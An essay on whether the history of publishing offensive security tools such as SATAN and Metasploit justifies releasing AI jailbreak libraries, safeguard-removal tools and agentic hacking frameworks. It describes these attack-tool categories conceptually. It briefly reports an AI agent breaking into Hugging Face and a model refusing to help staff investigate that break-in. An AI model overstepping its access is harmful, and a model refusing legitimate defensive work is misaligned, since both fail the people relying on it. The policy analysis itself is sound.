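# Publishing offensive security tools as a precedent for releasing AI attack libraries

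## What attack tools are and the argument for publishing them

Offensive security tools are programs that test the defences of computer systems by attacking them. Security researchers have long published such programs for anyone to download, without checking whether the person downloading has permission to attack anything. Developers now do the same with software that attacks language models, removes their protections, or directs them to break into computers. They mostly argue, as their predecessors did, that defenders need the tools to find their own weaknesses and that attackers either have them already or would soon build them. This argument combines several claims, and a claim can be true of one tool but false of another.

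### Exploits, penetration tests and jailbreaks

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to do something the system's owner did not allow. An exploit framework is a program that stores many exploits in one format and runs them on request, so its users don't have to write each one. Metasploit is the standard example. A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sets standards for testing public bodies, defines the practice in *CHECK penetration testing* as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Testers and criminals may therefore run the same software, and the only difference may be that testers have the owner's permission.

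Checking for weak passwords is an everyday test that needs an attack tool, because organisations store passwords in a scrambled form that administrators cannot read. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of the Interior (DOI) ran guessing software against its own department's list. The software was open source and the system cost less than $15,000, according to Federal Times' *1 in 5 government passwords were cracked by Interior’s own hack* (2023), and it recovered the passwords of 16% of accounts within 90 minutes. DOI OIG's *DOI Cybersecurity Threats* gives the final count as 18,174 of 85,944 active passwords, or 21%, including those of 362 senior employees. The most reused password was "Password-1234". It would satisfy a rule that requires only a capital letter, some digits and a punctuation mark, but guessing software finds it. The department agreed to the inspectors'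 eight recommendations. Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture later relied on a similar test for USDA OIG's *USDA’s Management of Password Security* (2025). A thief who stole either list could also have used free software to guess the passwords.

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software. Its developer adds safeguards, which are training, filters or rules meant to keep it from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many of the strongest models run only on computers that the developer controls, where it can monitor requests and block abusers. By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model and change its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found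 misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

### Three kinds of AI attack tool

A model-attack library, also called an automated red-teaming library, sends many adversarial inputs to a language model and scores the replies. Two examples are garak and PyRIT. The library leaves the model unchanged and gives the user a record of which inputs got past the safeguards. Any harm to other people comes later, if someone uses a working jailbreak to get dangerous help.

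A safeguard-removal tool alters an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. The user then has a changed copy of the model, which they can keep, use in private and share.

An AI hacking framework uses language models to break into computer systems, usually ones that belong to somebody else. The models work as agents, which means they can run programs and act on the results. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that such frameworks can automate and link the stages of an intrusion, from surveying a target to acting inside it. One of these frameworks, ARTEX, automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills, according to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026).

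These kinds overlap somewhat. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, used groups of small language models both to attack larger models and to look for flaws in software. Still, evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to another, mainly because some weaknesses are easier to repair than others. If a library exposes a jailbreak in a model that one company hosts, that company can change the model or its filters for every customer. An AI hacking framework exposes weaknesses in the networks of thousands of organisations, each of which must update its own machines. Nobody can remotely fix an altered open-weight model on someone else's computer. Quick repairs by model companies would therefore be poor evidence that publishing a hacking framework is safe.

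An AI attack library's success rate can also overstate danger because it may include harmless replies, while a count of break-ins made with a hacking framework includes only actual intrusions. When Riegler and colleagues attacked the model Claude Sonnet 4, an automated judge counted 40% of the attempts as successes, but one of the researchers read those replies and found no usable harmful content in any of them.

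The type of tool also affects whom its author can warn before publishing it. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can tell the software's maker and wait for a fix. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that this is hardly possible for an autonomous hacking agent, because it targets no particular flaw and so there is no particular vendor to tell.

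### The five premises

The defender-benefit argument is that publishing an attack tool protects more than it harms, because defenders need it and attackers gain little. *AVISE* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues in brief that if researchers stopped publishing red-teaming tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. The full argument has five premises.

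1. Attackers have the capability already or soon will.
2. Defenders cannot test or verify without the tool.
3. Defenders can repair what the tool reveals.
4. Publicity makes the responsible party repair it.
5. Restricting the tool fails, or costs honest users more than attackers.

One argument for publishing attack tools is that attackers already have them. Its strength depends on how much a published tool lets attackers do that they could not do without it. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, asked the ethical question in much these terms. The gain varies with the attacker, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, expect it to be largest in a "Goldilocks zone" of people with enough skill to apply published knowledge but too little to discover it. Code that is easy to run extends that zone to less skilled people. Proof that an intelligence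 service has a similar tool is therefore weak evidence that publication would not help an ordinary criminal. The argument is uncertain even for elite groups, because incident responders frequently find them using public tools and nobody can be sure they ever had private ones, as Bejtlich points out in *Security community tools help intruders*.

Evidence that equivalent tools were already circulating before a release would support the premise. Riegler and colleagues report that a draft scale from the AI company Anthropic for rating the severity of jailbreaks applies a similar test, scoring a jailbreak zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time and without extra expertise. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of small additions could each pass the test while together making attackers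 more capable. Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this problem by asking what decision a researcher would want the whole field to make, so the researcher can't justify publishing by saying that someone else would have done it anyway.

Riegler and colleagues rely on the first premise to defend the open release of their framework, but their own results make the case harder to make. A small model with hand-built components around it found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a test program, but without them it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. They accept that the expertise barrier is real for the median attacker, and answer that well-resourced groups could build such a system unaided, which leaves out the people in the Goldilocks zone.

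Attack data can count against the premise that attackers already know what gets published. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, in *Information Systems Research*, compares attacks on software flaws after full disclosure with attacks after limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. If attackers had generally known about the flaws already, the manner of disclosure should have mattered much less. The comparison covers vulnerabilities rather than tools, so it applies to tools only by analogy.

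**Defenders cannot do without the tool.** The password test is good evidence for this premise, since the inspectors found weak passwords by attacking them. Attack tools also let people check companies' claims that their products are secure, and Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* presents an ethical hack as proof to the contrary. The premise would fail for a given tool if defenders could get the same protection from a written description, a detector or an outside tester. *Whetstones* (2026) is a partial counter-example. It describes attacking software built to train a malware detector, and it publishes the whole defensive side but only an abstract account of the attacker. Other people can use the detector, but they cannot rerun the attack to check how hard the test was. The paper tries to fill that gap by measuring the attacker against commercial security products.

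Defenders' need for a tool does not by itself show that the tool should be public. A hospital may need a penetration test without needing every stranger to have the software. The argument for publishing therefore also depends on the fifth premise.

The argument for publishing assumes that defenders can repair the weaknesses they find. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. Software usually does well on both, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete fix was to abandon the master-key system in each building. For an attack tool, the relevant evidence is how many repairs people have installed, and how soon. If the tool still exploits the same weaknesses a year later, the assumption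 has failed, even if fixes are available.

Speed matters because attackers learn from publications too. Patrick Fussell, who leads adversary simulation at IBM, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that inexperienced attackers used to need time and practice to master a published technique, and that defenders used this delay to catch up. AI models shorten that delay.

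One premise of the argument for publishing attack tools is that publicity forces repairs. This matters most when the person who finds a weakness cannot fix it. A network's owner can change its settings, but a business that rents access to a language model cannot retrain the model. Vendors may also skimp on security if customers bear most of the loss. Happe and colleagues describe full disclosure, or publishing flaws or tools openly, as a way to force defenders to act. Cases in which vendors ignored private reports but acted after publication would support the premise. Cases in which they made repairs just as quickly after a private warning, or in which there was no identifiable party to embarrass, would count against it. Publishing a result also differs from publishing the tool that produced it. The Interior Department agreed to change its practices after its inspectors reported how many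 passwords they had cracked, and the inspectors did not need to release a new tool.

**Restriction fails or hurts the wrong people.** These two claims need different evidence. Recent withdrawals support the first. ARTEX's developer took it down, but Cox (2026), in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, spoke to several people who were still distributing it. The company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI, an AI penetration-testing tool, after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Both cases are evidence that recalling a published tool does not work. They don't show what would have happened if the developers had never published the tools, or had used vetted access, which limits a tool to users whose identity and purpose have been checked.

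Tools that stayed private would be better evidence of whether withholding tools helps, and some may exist. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of AI hacking prototypes, found public source code for at least 21 of them, or 39%. Withholding any unpublished ones achieved little if attackers soon acquired equivalents.

The second claim, made by Riegler and colleagues, is that vetting would fall hardest on defenders, regulators and buyers with few resources, while barely affecting well-funded attackers. Scriptjunkie's *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), from an earlier debate among security practitioners, lists a related benefit of open code, that people without privilege can learn from it and show their skill. Happe and colleagues describe a case in which an agent belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The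 platform's preferred model refused to help with the investigation because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the staff turned to an open-weight model. One refusal cannot establish that restrictions hinder honest users more than attackers. That would require knowing how many legitimate users the restrictions turned away or delayed, and how long they held attackers back.

### Whether most users must be defenders

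None of the five premises includes a claim about what share of a tool's users are defenders. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Miessler, in *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, says the crucial question is whether a tool adds to the defence of the population. Both tests concern the size of the effects, and the share of users who are defenders is a poor guide to that size.

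The argument for publishing an attack tool holds only if the protection that defenders gain and pass on exceeds the harm that attackers could not have done without the tool. A majority of defenders among the users is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If a thousand people download a model-attack library and only ten work on defence, the release could still do more good than harm, provided those ten work for the model's provider and their repairs reach millions of customers. If nine in ten users of an AI hacking framework are honest testers who each repair one network, the remaining tenth could still outweigh them if each attacks hundreds of organisations that they could not have attacked before. The number of defenders matters more in the second case because each repair protects only the network where the tester made it.

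## How the security field came to accept public exploit frameworks

Security practitioners came to accept public attack tools over about fifteen years, largely because of two programs. SATAN, released in 1995, found weaknesses in networks but did not exploit them, while Metasploit, released in 2003, used weaknesses to break in. Critics objected to both on similar grounds. The dispute returned in 2019, when people who investigate break-ins asked why researchers still gave their tools to everyone.

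### SATAN

In 1993, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, two specialists in Unix security, explained why administrators should attack their own networks. They wrote in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* that administrators were often unaware of anything beyond the most trivial attacks, and that seeing a system as an intruder does would help them decide how to protect it. Farmer and Venema had written a program for this, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN), and promised to publish it.

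SATAN examined the computers on a network from outside, identified the services each one offered, and checked whether important access controls were missing. It gave the user a tutorial with a remedy for each problem. Dietz (1995), in *Summary*, reprinted a statement in which Venema said that SATAN had no further level that broke into systems. Venema called SATAN a two-edged sword, but said that intruders already had more intrusive tools. He and Farmer also had such tools and chose not to give them away. They released SATAN in stages. Expert sites got it in February 1995, and selected major sites got it in mid-March, when the public could read the documentation. Everyone could download the program on 5 April.

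Some of the press expected the release of SATAN to be a disaster. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, quoted an industry newspaper that compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Brown also reported that Silicon Graphics had fired Farmer over the plan, though Farmer described a mutual agreement to part. A more serious objection was that SATAN let anyone with a Unix computer use known flaws. Other people had already published every flaw it looked for, but in practice only dedicated administrators had known where to find the details.

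The CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations deal with break-ins, took this objection seriously without opposing the release. In its advisory *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), issued two days before the tool came out, CERT agreed that the flaws were not new but judged that an easy, widely available tool would still raise the threat to sites that had not fixed them. It also warned that others might extend SATAN to break in. CERT then listed a fix or precaution for each of the eleven weaknesses that the test version probed. That is hard to reconcile with The New York Times's complaint, reprinted by SATAN's developers in *Quotes about SATAN*, that the program found flaws "for which we have no solutions". A free detector for SATAN scans, Courtney, also appeared quickly, according to *SUMMARY :SATAN*, a digest from a mailing list for system administrators.

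Farmer and Venema had considered giving SATAN only to trustworthy people. In the *Philosophical Musings* section of its documentation, they explained that undesirable users would get it anyway, while arbitrary rules would shut out people with a legitimate need. They cited history without giving specific cases, but Christopher Klaus, who had written a rival scanner, described one involving SATAN itself. In a message that Dietz reprinted, Klaus said an old copy was circulating among hackers four weeks before the public release. He also pointed out that his own scanner had been on the internet for two years.

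SATAN is therefore a precedent for publishing a program that reports known, repairable flaws after a warning period, but a poor one for publishing software that breaks into systems, because its authors deliberately withheld that capability.

### Metasploit's design and growth

H. D. Moore, who also writes as hdm, worked as a penetration tester in the early 2000s, mostly for small banks and credit unions. In *Metasploit and Money*, hdm (2010) recalls that his team depended on a huge collection of public and semi-underground exploits and tried three times to organize it. Much of the code worked only against particular versions of the target software. The programmers rarely documented its limits, so a tester who needed a small change had to build a copy of the target to experiment on. Moore told The Decibel Podcast, in *HD Moore, Founder and CEO of Metasploit/ RunZero*, that some exploits also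 contained hidden back doors, which ruled them out for paid work. His managers refused to set aside time for a better collection, so he built one in his own time.

A payload is the code that an exploit runs on its target. It might give the tester a command line on the target or a view of its screen. Exploit writers commonly embedded a payload in the public exploit itself, so replacing an outdated payload meant rewriting the attack. Metasploit separated the two and gave each a standard format. A user chose an exploit and then a payload that suited the target, and the framework joined them. Metasploit's *developers guide* presents this as a uniform model that lets exploit writers reuse large pieces of code instead of copying them.

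This design made each addition more valuable. Version 3.0 had 177 exploits and 104 payloads, according to TechRepublic's *Metasploit Reloaded*. If every payload had worked with every exploit, those 281 parts would have made 18,408 attacks. The real number was smaller, since a payload for one operating system will not usually run on another, but one new part could still add many combinations. For example, version 3.0 introduced three exploits for flaws in Windows wireless drivers, along with a component that let them carry any Metasploit payload, according to the release notes on Rapid7's blog (2007). This saved a great deal of work for both testers and criminals, who could download the same software.

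The first version of Metasploit came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Most people either ignored it or told its creator, H D Moore, that it was a terrible idea or badly made. One of the harshest critics, known as spoonm, became the project's second developer, and together they released a complete rewrite with 19 exploits in April 2004. Experienced exploit writers then dismissed it as a toy for people who could not write their own exploits. By his own account, Moore replied that the team had rewritten all 19 exploits from scratch and improved most of them.

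Metasploit remained a spare-time project until October 2009, when the security company Rapid7 bought it. In Rapid7's announcement, Moore said that he and another developer would work on it full time, and that the company had no plans to change its open licence. The framework had 445 exploits around the time of the sale and 613 a year later, when Rapid7 reported that the number of active users had grown fivefold. By then Rapid7 was selling commercial editions, and some of that revenue paid for work on the free one.

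### Moore's reasons and his critics

Moore has given several reasons for publishing exploits, some of them more about his own safety than about anyone's defence. His most practical reason is that a working exploit settles whether a machine is vulnerable. Users told him that they had persuaded their employers to install patches by breaking into unpatched servers. A friend at a company that made cash machines used one of Moore's exploits to show that the machines needed a Windows patch, but the company was unconvinced until Blaster, a self-spreading program, infected them through the same flaw. As Moore tells it, Blaster used Metasploit's payload. His story is evidence that the demonstration was accurate, but also that an attacker had saved work by copying from Metasploit.

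Public exploits also give the makers of detection software something to test against. Gasperson's *Portrait* quotes a Metasploit blog post in which Moore described a vendor that sold laptops with Metasploit on them just to show customers that its product could detect it. Moore was annoyed that the vendor never sent back a correction or a suggestion, but it had still used the framework for defence.

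Moore argued that clean, public exploits had "helped level the playing field" with criminals. He told TechTarget, in *Metasploit Review*, published shortly before the project's tenth anniversary, that attackers had been the first to use nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for browsers and similar programs, and that his team had copied the attacks and cleaned them up. If so, Metasploit gave the original attackers nothing new, but it gave their methods to everyone else, sometimes before a patch existed. TechTarget describes a flaw in Java, then common in web browsers, for which Metasploit included an exploit before Oracle had issued a patch. Until Oracle did, administrators could test for the flaw but not patch it.

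Moore also wanted to put pressure on software companies. A consortium of large vendors had proposed rules for reporting flaws that excluded the sharing of exploits, and he thought this left software buyers with no power. The vendors pushed back hard. On The Decibel Podcast, he said that people at Microsoft had left messages threatening to end his employer's partnership unless it fired him. The employer's customers, conservative banks, disliked the project so much that for years the company concealed that he worked there. Police and prosecutors often did not distinguish between publishing an exploit and using one, and for about ten years his wife kept a separate fund for his bail.

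Moore says criminals also attacked the project, because publication made useless the exploits that had worked only while nobody else knew about them. Though the evidence is his own, it supports his case, because publication evidently hurt some skilled attackers even if it helped less skilled ones.

Moore told Gasperson that many administrators thought him more useful to attackers than to defenders, while nearly all penetration testers thought the opposite. Their jobs may explain some of this difference, since testers used the exploits and administrators had to fix the flaws the exploits exposed. Moore believed that openness would always favour defenders in the long term because it pushed them to close the holes attackers relied on.

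Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at the research firm Spire Security, gave TechTarget the best reply to this argument. He accepted that an organisation could lower its own risk by testing with Metasploit, but thought the combined risk to everyone rose because attackers could strike long before most organisations could patch. Securosis, another research firm, noted that contributors sometimes turned a new exploit into a Metasploit module within hours. The long-term benefit Moore described depends on organisations catching up with their patching, and neither he nor Lindstrom gave TechTarget figures on whether they did.

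David Litchfield, a researcher who defended Metasploit, had seen this danger in his own work. In 2003, SQL Slammer infected 75,000 systems, even though a patch already existed, with an attack based largely on code Litchfield had presented at a conference. Litchfield told TechTarget that the episode had made him weigh the consequences of publishing, but he still thought that without tools like Metasploit, only attackers would be armed.

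In 2011 Josh Corman, a security executive, summarised the worry as "HD Moore's Law": "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". This slogan is not a measurement. The number of exploits in Metasploit rose by 38% in the year after Rapid7 bought it, but casual attackers did not necessarily become 38% more powerful, since one exploit for a common program can matter more than dozens for rare ones. Corman's point is easier to use as a minimum standard. An organisation should at least be able to withstand attacks that use Metasploit, because anyone can download it for free. Mike Rothman of Securosis drew that lesson for TechTarget, and added that the framework had helped many bad people to attack successfully.

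Marcus Ranum, then at the security company Tenable, had once been sure that Metasploit increased risk. He later came to believe that attackers and defenders evolve together, and that public tools force administrators to strengthen systems they would otherwise neglect. He said nobody knew enough to tell whether the overall effect was good or bad.

### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

The argument resumed in December 2019, after a new version came out of PowerShell Empire, a public framework for controlling Windows computers after a break-in. Its developers predicted that state hacking groups and malware authors would keep using it. Bejtlich asked on Twitter why, in that case, they were improving it. The notes to a podcast episode, *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), include many of the replies.

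Andrew Thompson made the fullest case against publication. He worked for FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigates break-ins, and could see which tools intruders used. In a summary that Miessler quotes, Thompson wrote that offensive security and its tools serve the interests of security, but that releasing the tools on the public internet "is not the best way to do it". According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a long reply to him, he saw "no viable justification" for unrestricted release.

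Thompson divided a threat into motive, opportunity and capability. He considered a newly discovered flaw an opportunity, and said that someone who automates its use creates a capability. *Misconceptions* counters that knowledge of a flaw is already a capability and that the opportunity is a vulnerable machine, which defenders can remove. This changes the labels but doesn't refute most of Thompson's point, since *Misconceptions* also grants that attacks need less expertise as explanations and tools accumulate.

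Bejtlich described two more harms of publishing tools. Investigators can sometimes identify an intruder by an unusual tool, but not if anyone could have downloaded it. Elite groups also attack a limited number of targets, whereas a public tool gives every criminal similar methods. Bejtlich still doubted that anybody could persuade researchers to keep their work private, and asked only that they publish advice on detection and countermeasures with each tool.

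Many testers answered that public tools are the easiest to catch, because defenders can study the code, write detection rules for it and practise against it. *Misconceptions* accepts that public tools make an attack campaign easier to set up, but argues that attackers who use them unmodified are much more likely to get caught. Catching them, however, requires someone to monitor for attacks. One participant in the Twitter debate said that even the dozen full-time detection staff at their organisation struggled to keep up. Miessler cites a 2018 survey by the research company Gartner of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, 35% of which had no cybersecurity staff. Miessler favoured more public tools when people could learn from them, and was willing to discuss controls on the rest.

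Defenders of publication also said that criminals would write their own tools. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a post in support of Thompson, treats this as the best argument on the other side and replies that criminals have limited time and money, so building a tool leaves them less to spend on something else. That reply is sound for criminals who could build the tool themselves, and publication gives even more help to those who could not. Neither post estimates the cost or delay, so the size of the benefit from withholding a tool remains unknown.

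On restriction, *Misconceptions* argues, as SATAN's developers had, that vetting shuts out honest users but not determined attackers. It cites cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool whose makers vetted buyers, and the theft and publication of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. *Adding to the Dialogue* agrees that restriction would mean gatekeeping, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad. It points to medicine, which has licensed practitioners and prescription drugs, and favors letting people earn access to some tools by showing skill and good judgment. This part of the dispute was about what kind of occupation penetration testing should be, so figures on misuse alone could not have resolved it.

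Caudill wrote in January 2020 that the controversy had largely died down, though it had not ended in agreement. He expected ten researchers to draw the line between helping and harming users in at least ten places, and suggested deciding case by case, using questions such as whether a patch existed, whether people had had time to install it, and whether they could check their own exposure without the tool. He remained unsure about his decision to explain in public how he had broken a piece of ransomware's encryption. The explanation could help victims recover their files, but it also showed the criminals which mistakes to correct.

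### What argument settled and what habit settled

By 2020 hardly anyone in the dispute denied that testing a system by attacking it is useful, and Thompson himself said it was. Most of those who favoured publication also accepted that intruders use public tools. One wrote that nobody doubted the evidence, only the conclusions that critics drew from it. Experience also gave some support to the claim that publication pushes vendors to fix flaws. Coleman and Goerzen describe in *anti security* how hackers in the 1990s and early 2000s shamed software companies into patching their products. That is good evidence for publishing a flaw that a vendor has ignored. It applies less well to a tool like Empire, which intruders use after breaking in, because there may be no single flaw for a vendor to patch.

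The security field did not resolve by argument whether public tools reduce harm overall or whether everyone should have them, but it settled the second question in practice by continuing to publish. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman trace how hackers became trusted professionals, partly by winning acceptance for openly publishing flaws. Metasploit then helped newcomers enter the same profession. Moore recalls that contributing to the project gave people in countries with few technology employers a first job reference, though he later learned that some contributors had gone to work for cybercriminals. Thousands of testers learned their trade using the framework, and after 2009 a company earned money from it.

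Moore told The Decibel Podcast that much of his reason for giving Metasploit away was "keeping me out of jail". He could either control access tightly or spread the tool so widely that even the people who wanted to prosecute him would depend on it. He says wide release worked. When governments discussed arms controls on exploit tools, supporters of the controls wanted Metasploit left out because everyone relied on it.

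The law did not endorse the practice either. According to *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering*, the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires members to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crimes. Germany and Britain passed laws against "hacking tools", but the paper's authors knew of no prosecution of a security researcher. Researchers could therefore keep publishing even though no court or legislature had accepted their reasons for doing so.

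This history makes Metasploit a weaker precedent than its popularity suggests. Withdrawing a tool that thousands of testers rely on would hurt them, which is a good reason to keep it available. That reason doesn't apply to a new tool that nobody depends on yet. Its author has to justify publishing it with the original arguments, and the dispute faded before the ones about overall harm were settled.

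Not everyone in the field followed the norm. In a case that Santa Clara University uses to teach ethics, members of Salesforce's attack team planned to publish Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time to produce new variants of malicious code from days to seconds. An executive ordered them not to release the code and then told them to cancel their conference talk, which they gave anyway. *Misconceptions* supports publishing but says that most attack teams its author knows keep their tools private so that the tools work for longer. In 2021 the Dutch testing company Outflank began selling its private tools to other teams, partly because security products were catching public ones (Outflank, 2021). Testers who wanted to imitate a more careful intruder were evidently prepared to pay for tools that were not public.

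## What published security tools have done for defenders and for attackers

Published attack tools have helped both defenders and attackers, but researchers know far more about the help to attackers. Security companies can count the traces left by intruders who use public tools, but they have no comparable record of the attacks prevented when a tester closes a hole first. Paul Litvak, who mapped attackers' use of these tools for the Israeli security company Intezer, told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits were still missing (*Malware cartographers offer their insights*, 2020).

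### What defenders gain

A working exploit can show whether a patch worked. Vulnerability scanners, which organisations use to find known flaws, often rely on signs such as the software's version number. Those signs can be misleading if the patch failed to install properly or nobody has restarted the machine. Running the exploit tests for the flaw more directly. If it succeeds, the flaw is still open, but a failure could mean either that the machine is safe or that the exploit doesn't suit that version of the software.

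This check only helps once somebody has installed the patch. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned a study from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws that became public in 2019 and that attackers exploited. Organisations typically fixed half of the vulnerable machines within about a month of the patch, but took about five months to fix 80%. During those months, the usual problem was that nobody had installed the patch. An exploit can demonstrate that problem, but somebody still has to install the patch.

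Defenders can also study a public tool's code and write rules that detect it. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) gives the best worked example. Many attackers copy a library, a piece of code that does one job inside a larger program, so a defender has to recognise a fragment of a bigger file. The simplest rule looks for text that the library's author left in the code, but Litvak says he had seen malware authors remove such text once they noticed it.

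Litvak instead searched for the instructions themselves, which are harder to disguise. He used several versions of a compiler to translate a library's source code into processor instructions. He then looked for short sequences of instructions that seemed unique to the library and were nearly the same across compiler versions, leaving blanks where small details varied. He wrote these patterns as a rule in YARA, a language for describing malicious files by their patterns, and tested it on known copies of the library and on the file-scanning service VirusTotal. The first version also matched programs that did not contain the library, so he added another sequence to make the rule more specific.

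This method has caught real malware. In June 2020, according to The Daily Swig, Intezer searched for programs containing a library called MemoryModule and found many tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean state group, that security products had almost entirely missed. Public source code made the search easier because the researchers could prepare for variants before they saw them in an attack. But Lazarus was using that code because somebody had published it. The detection rule is a real gain for defenders, but part of that gain offsets harm that publication had done them.

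Tool authors can make their tools easier to detect by leaving unusual values in the code, as Litvak advised, according to ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source* (2020). His example was Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows login details, which by default creates login tickets that last ten years. Ordinary networks do not issue such tickets, so defenders can search for them. Careful attackers will change the default, so the search may catch only those who don't know about it.

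Training is harder to assess. Litvak (2020), summarising the debate in *VB2020*, lists two educational arguments for publication, that it teaches defenders and that it brings newcomers into an industry short of trained people. Patrick Fussell of IBM recalls that several attack techniques became widely understood because one person explained them, another built a tool and a third worked out how to detect them. Neither author measures how much anyone learned. The educational argument is also stronger for old tools than for new ones, because a beginner can learn how intruders move through a network from a ten-year-old program that every security product recognises.

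Finally, exploits help people persuade others to act, and Moore's users said they had used them to persuade their employers. If this happened often enough, organisations should fix flaws sooner when exploit code appears early. The Cyentia Institute tested that idea in Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), using records from nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code came out before the patch and 53 days when the patch came first, and Kenna rejected the claim that early exploits speed up repairs.

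That conclusion is a little too strong. The researchers counted days from when a flaw entered the public catalogue, and the slower group is the flaws whose patches came out after the exploit. Some of those patches were probably late, which alone might explain a ten-day difference. Kenna also dismissed the argument that early exploit code makes vendors release patches sooner, but it had measured how quickly customers installed patches, not how quickly vendors released them. The data are still evidence against the idea that early exploit code persuades customers to install patches so much faster that it outweighs the delay.

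### What attackers save

Litvak's map is the most detailed evidence of which groups have used published tools. *The OST map* describes how he compiled leading open-source projects with many settings to see what code patterns they could produce, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. Intezer had labelled thousands of samples with the names of the groups that used them, so a match linked a group to a tool. The Daily Swig counts 80 projects checked this way and 29 script-based tools added from other companies' reports, which makes 109, but ZDNet gives a total of 129.

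Attackers who used published tools ranged from low-level criminals to governments. Five well-known attackers, including Lazarus and the criminal operation TrickBot, had used the same library for memory injection, which hides malicious code inside a running program. Memory injection libraries and remote access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from afar, were among the most widely adopted projects. Litvak especially doubted the benefits of remote access tools and similar frameworks, because they give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next break-in.

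He divided the borrowers by skill. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that revealed the copying. More capable criminals adapted public tools and combined them with their own. The most sophisticated groups, often working for states, used public code sparingly inside private toolsets. The least skilled groups probably could not have written the code they copied, so publication gave them a new capability, whereas it mainly saved state groups programming time.

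ZDNet also reports that attackers seldom adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to use, even when the advantages were obvious. Litvak suggested that researchers deliberately make the tools they publish more complicated. That might keep unskilled criminals from using them, but it would also exclude the overworked administrators whom easy tools are supposed to help.

Litvak also went through thousands of companies' reports on attackers, dating back to 2015, and found that references to open-source tools rose steadily. This is weaker evidence than the code matches, because companies may have published more reports or become better at recognising the tools, and either would raise the count without any change in what attackers did.

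*From Defense to Offense*, a study by Hilt and Zahravi for the security company Trend Micro, describes several ways attackers use code that testers have published. Some run the whole project unchanged. If security products already recognise it, an attacker may wrap it in a custom program that hides it until it runs. Others use the project as a template, adding their own code and cutting functions they do not need. APT41, which the study calls a nation-state actor, used a testing tool that sends commands through Google Sheets and Google Drive, where they resemble ordinary office traffic.

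Hilt and Zahravi searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for tools likely to attract attackers. They used a language model to flag projects whose descriptions suggested they might be harmful, then checked those by hand. They also treated a project's popularity on GitHub and discussion of it on criminal forums as warning signs. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but popularity does not measure misuse, because students and testers also make projects popular. Trend Micro's full research paper adds that criminals take code from leaks, blogs and hacking forums, which would remain available if testers stopped publishing.

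Attackers still adopt newly published tools. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that a growing number of attackers, some of them connected to Russian ransomware gangs, were using AdaptixC2, an open-source program made for penetration testing that controls computers after a break-in. Criminals who cannot download such a program may have other ways to get one. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists buying tools, stealing them and cracking trial versions. Each of these takes more money, effort or risk than a free download, and sparing attackers that difference is part of how publication helps them.

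Public tools also help attackers stay anonymous, as Bejtlich had warned in 2019. Litvak gave The Daily Swig the example of Turla, an espionage group that Western governments link to Russia's security service. Turla had used Metasploit for the first stage of its break-ins for two years. If an attempt failed, the group could withdraw, leaving only traces of Metasploit that might have come from almost anybody, and the victim would not learn that a state had targeted it.

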